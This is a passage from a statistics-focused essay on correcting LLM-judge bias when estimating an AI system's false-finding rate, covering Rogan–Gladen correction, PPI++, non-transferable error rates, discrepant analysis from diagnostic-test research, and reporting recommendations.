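Both ranges treat the sensitivity as exactly known and ignore chance in the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance that includes everything:

*Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²*

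Here *n* is the number of findings the judge ruled on, *m₀* is the number of false findings used to measure its specificity, and *m₁* is the number of valid findings used to measure its sensitivity. Because the formula divides by *J*², a poor judge makes the result very imprecise. If *J* is 0.2, the standard error is five times as large as the numerator alone would give.

Suppose experts also identified 40 valid findings, of which the judge had accepted 36. If we treat the 120 matches as fixed and use Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval for the false-finding rate runs from about 17% to 34%. About 60% of the variance comes from having only 80 findings to judge, and about a third comes from uncertainty in the specificity. The interval is for the model's rate on similar papers, so it is wider than an interval for these 80 findings alone.

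Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw judge scores almost never did. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

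Evaluators can narrow the interval by choosing what experts check. Lee and colleagues show that the best split is roughly

*m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]*

In the example, this ratio is 1.6, so a budget of 80 checks should cover about 50 false findings and 30 valid ones. A suggested first step is a pilot with about ten of each to get rough error rates. Both splits are hard to arrange because nobody knows which findings are false until an expert has ruled on them.

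Sampling by the judge's verdict is easier, but it requires weighting the error rates, as in the earlier example of 900 accepted and 100 rejected findings, and the variance formula no longer holds. A bootstrap can handle this design. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses one for all intervals, randomly resampling the checked and unchecked items thousands of times and repeating the whole calculation each time.

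### When experts should rule on the findings themselves

Experts who could test the judge could instead measure the false-finding rate directly. In the example, if they ruled on a random 40 of the 80 unlisted findings, they would put the rate between about 21% and 29%. This range is narrower than the one from testing the judge on 40 false findings, even though calculating that one meant treating the judge's sensitivity as known. Measuring the rate directly also takes less work, because experts would rule on 40 findings rather than the 64 or so similar findings needed to identify 40 false ones.

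A larger set of findings doesn't necessarily change this. Lee and colleagues compared the two ways of using a fixed number of human labels when the judge can rule on an unlimited number of items. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge can be more precise only if both are above about 0.85 and the valid share isn't too close to 0 or 1. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. The judge in the example is not accurate enough at a valid share of 37.5%.

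With a few dozen unlisted findings, it's best to have experts rule on all of them. A corrected judge makes more sense when there are thousands of findings, the judge is very accurate, and evaluators want separate rates for many types of finding.

PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference, combines the experts' checks with the judge's verdicts. It starts with the valid share among the findings that experts checked, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on all the findings and its acceptance rate on the checked ones. The less informative the judge is, the smaller the fraction. With a useless judge, the estimate is the experts' own, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot give a usable estimate.

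### When valid findings are rare

If only 2 of the 80 unlisted findings are valid, the judge still accepts about 17, including both valid findings most of the time and about 16 of the 78 false ones. The true false-finding rate is 39%, but the adjudicated rate is about 31%. Worse, an evaluator might report that the model found 17 real errors missing from the key, when about nine in ten of those findings are false.

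Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They use a model to label a daily sample and estimate the share of views that go to posts that break the platform's rules. If 0.1% of views go to such posts, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable posts would report 0.19%, almost double the true rate. Missed violations can't distort the figure this much, because even a model that caught only half of them would lower it by at most half.

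Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to avoid false alarms while maintaining a minimum detection rate. It monitors the labeller's errors and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the published figure only when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured level. The judge in the example is far above that threshold, with a 20% rate of wrongly accepted findings and a measured level of 46%.

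The correction is also imprecise when valid findings are rare. With 2 valid findings, it gives the right answer on average, but the judge could easily accept 15 findings instead of 17, which would make the estimate negative. Lee and colleagues set negative estimates to zero. The specificity range from 40 checked cases is consistent with anywhere from 0 to about 11 valid findings.

A better estimate requires checking the judge on many more false findings. To show that it wrongly accepts no more than 0.1% of them, experts would need to see it reject about 3,000 without a mistake. Dobi and colleagues also plan their human checks mainly around acceptable posts.

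When false findings are rare, the reported rate depends most on the judge's sensitivity, the share of valid findings it accepts. Even if every flag were valid, a panel that wrongly rejected 3% of them would produce the 3% false-flag rate that Zubeldia and colleagues report for the leading systems' general flags.

### When the judge's error rates don't transfer

A judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on the share of findings that are valid. Evaluators can therefore measure its error rates on one set of findings and use them on another with a different share of valid findings, as long as the judge is just as likely to accept a valid finding and just as likely to reject a false one in both sets.

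The share of accepted findings that are valid changes with the share of valid findings in the whole set. In the original example, 27 of the 37 accepted findings are valid (73%), as are 3 of the 43 rejected ones (7%). Applying those percentages to the set with only 2 valid findings would give an estimate of about 17, whereas using sensitivity and specificity gives the correct answer of 2. Lee and colleagues' simulations show the same thing, and PPI-type estimates also became biased when the checked set and the test set had different shares of valid findings.

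The judge's sensitivity and specificity can still differ between tested models. Suppose a second model has the same 120 matches, 30 valid unlisted findings and 50 false ones, but its false findings are more convincing. The judge's specificity for this model is 0.60, so it accepts 20 of the false findings, compared with 10 for the first model. The second model's adjudicated rate is therefore 16.5%, compared with 21.5% for the first, although its findings are no more accurate. A same-family effect could also produce this difference.

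Using the first model's specificity to correct the second model's rate makes the comparison worse. The corrected rates are 25% and 17.9%, so a false gap of 5 points grows to 7. Fiedler derives the general formula for this bias in the estimated valid share. If *Δq₁* and *Δq₀* are the tested model's true sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, and *J* is calculated from the borrowed ones, then

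*bias = [θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J*

In the example, this is (0.625 × 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.18, or about 14 of the 80 findings. The same mismatch causes a much larger error when *J* is low.

Fiedler shows how badly real judges' errors can distort reported rates. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge decided whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer. The judge saw neither the model's final choice nor an answer key, so the task resembles adjudication. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

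| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with each model's own checked answers | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

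In biology, the judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first, and correcting both models with the same error rates greatly increased its lead. Using separate error rates for each model avoided false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the better model first but overestimated its lead.

The mathematics result is more worrying because the error was harder to foresee. The judge's *J* was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Applying the same correction to both models still produced a wrong answer with high confidence. Finding no significant difference in the judge's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the same error rates can be used for both models.

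Raw comparisons can also be right by luck. On law questions, the same judge put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6. But it scored the models at 72% and 70% when they had answered only 33% and 31% of the questions correctly. The tested models are small, and today's strongest judges would probably do better on these questions. For comparisons between models, it still seems best to have experts check a random sample of each model's findings and to use PPI++.

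Error rates also fail to transfer when the checked findings are easier to judge than the real ones. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test may look excellent in a study of very healthy and very sick people because the difficult cases in between are missing. Known-false controls can cause the same problem. Suppose the judge rejects 98% of crude fabrications but only 80% of the model's own false findings. Correcting with the 98% figure gives an estimated false-finding rate of 19.9%, which is further from the true 25% than the uncorrected 21.5%.

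A judge's overall specificity also depends on the mix of findings. A judge might have a specificity of 0.95 on arithmetic and 0.65 on questions of interpretation. Its overall specificity is 0.80 if the false findings are split evenly between the two types, but 0.71 if four in five are about interpretation. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for each type, correcting within each type and adding up the results. This requires enough checked findings of every type.

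A random sample of the findings being scored avoids most of these problems. Dobi and colleagues use the same sampling method for the posts they check as for the rest, because a set chosen for convenience might misstate the errors on widely seen posts. Evaluators should also repeat the measurement when they change the judge's prompt or model version.

### Re-checking only the unlisted findings

Everything so far assumes that the 120 matches are correct. Adjudication can't test this assumption, because only unlisted findings go to the judge. A finding may be counted as a match because it names the right table, even though its claim about the table is wrong. The key may also contain a mistake, such as a planted "error" that is actually harmless.

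If 8 of the 120 matched findings are false, the true false-finding rate is 58 of 200, or 29%. Those eight are not sent to the judge, so the reported rate would be 25% even if the judge made no errors. Some of the five detections that Zubeldia and colleagues' human annotator rejected may be wrong matches like these.

The judge also re-checks only the findings that strict scoring counts as false, so it can move findings from false to valid but never from valid to false. This means it can only lower the false-finding rate. A judge that flipped a coin would accept 40 of the 80 findings and lower the rate from 40% to 20%, which is below both the real judge's 21.5% and the true rate.

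Medical researchers have argued about this practice for decades under the name discrepant analysis. A new test for an infection may detect cases that the older reference test misses, so researchers give an additional test to people on whom the two disagree, change the reference result where the additional test contradicts it, and recalculate the new test's accuracy. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes a version in which researchers retest only people who were positive on the new test and negative on the old one. This version most closely parallels judging unlisted findings and adding the confirmed ones to the key.

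The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advises against using results revised by retesting only the people on whom two tests disagree. In its worked example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The old and new tests disagree on nine people, and a perfect third test shows that the new test was right about eight of them. But both tests are wrong about seven other people, missing six who have the condition and flagging one who doesn't. Those seven are never retested because the two tests agree on them.

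The table shows how the revision affects precision and sensitivity, calculated from the FDA's counts. Precision is the share of the new test's positive results that are right, and sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects.

| Measure for the new test | Truth | Compared with the old test | After retesting disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 44/45 = 97.8% | 40/45 = 88.9% | 45/45 = 100% |
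| Sensitivity | 44/51 = 86.3% | 40/44 = 90.9% | 45/46 = 97.8% |

Retesting brings precision closer to its true value, because it covers every positive result that the old test didn't confirm. The only remaining error comes from the one person whom both tests wrongly flagged, who corresponds to a false finding that matches the key. Sensitivity moves further from its true value, because the revised reference still omits the six people whom both tests missed.

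An accurate judge can improve an estimate of precision but not of recall, because the answer key still lacks the errors that every system missed.

The medical literature is mostly critical of discrepant analysis. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the method usually overestimates a test's performance. Defenders have replied that it gives less biased estimates of specificity than the old reference alone, which for these infections was a laboratory culture. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputes this and calls the method unscientific. The FDA's example supports a limited version of the defence for precision, but the example assumes a perfect third test. An AI judge is more like an imperfect third test, which the FDA warns provides little or no usable information about performance.

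Researchers still use the method, and it can greatly change the reported rates. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, resolving disagreements raised the precision of a new test from 71.0% to 84.3%. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, the new test's agreement with the reference on positive samples rose to 95.3% after further testing, even though 34 of the 62 disagreements remained unresolved.

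*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* takes a more careful approach. The researchers ran a third test on 86 disagreements between the new test and the reference, and it agreed with the new test 55 times and with the reference 31 times. They published those counts but didn't use them to change any result, because the third test was also imperfect and had covered only the disagreements.

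According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate of sensitivity and specificity requires a true reference standard and retesting at least some of the cases where the two tests agree. For evaluators, that means having experts check a random sample of matches as well as unlisted findings. If they check 30 of the 120 matches and 2 are false, the estimate for all 120 is 8 false matches. Estimating recall would also require searching part of the material for errors that no system reported.

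### What to publish

Readers need enough figures to repeat the calculation with their own assumptions. For the example, with no undecided findings and 40 valid and 40 false findings used to test the judge, a report could contain:

| What to publish | In the example |
|---|---|
| Number of findings with each outcome | 120 matched, 37 accepted, 43 rejected, 0 undecided |
| Strict false-finding rate | 80/200 = 40% |
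| Adjudicated rate | 43/200 = 21.5% |
| Corrected rate, with the method and interval | 25% by Rogan–Gladen (17% to 34%) |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | 36/40 and 32/40 |
| Findings and verdicts discarded, with reasons | None |

The FDA recommends publishing fractions as well as percentages, since 4 out of 5 and 32 out of 40 are both 80%, but 32 out of 40 is stronger evidence. Fiedler says reports should state which sources of uncertainty an interval covers and whether the compared models share the judge's error rates. If they do, the report should include the difference in *J* between the models, with its own interval. The report should also include the results of any checks on matches.

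When the judge can't decide whether some findings are valid, evaluators can publish two rates, one counting all of those findings as valid and the other counting them all as false, as the FDA suggests for medical tests with unclear results. To correct for judge errors, they can treat "undecidable" as a rejection, provided they did the same when they measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

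Readers also need the number of discarded findings. For example, discarding 20 of the judge's 43 rejections because of failed quotes would lower the rate from 21.5% (43 of 200) to 12.8% (23 of 180).

Kwon points out that the tested system can also raise its precision by deleting mostly findings that are likely to be wrong before it reports them, but the report doesn't show how many real errors it deleted as well. When Kwon's own system began to require agreement between models from different families, its error rate fell, but so did the number of findings it kept, from eight to six. This single observation doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Evaluators who can see the deleted findings should publish how many there were and have experts check a sample of them.
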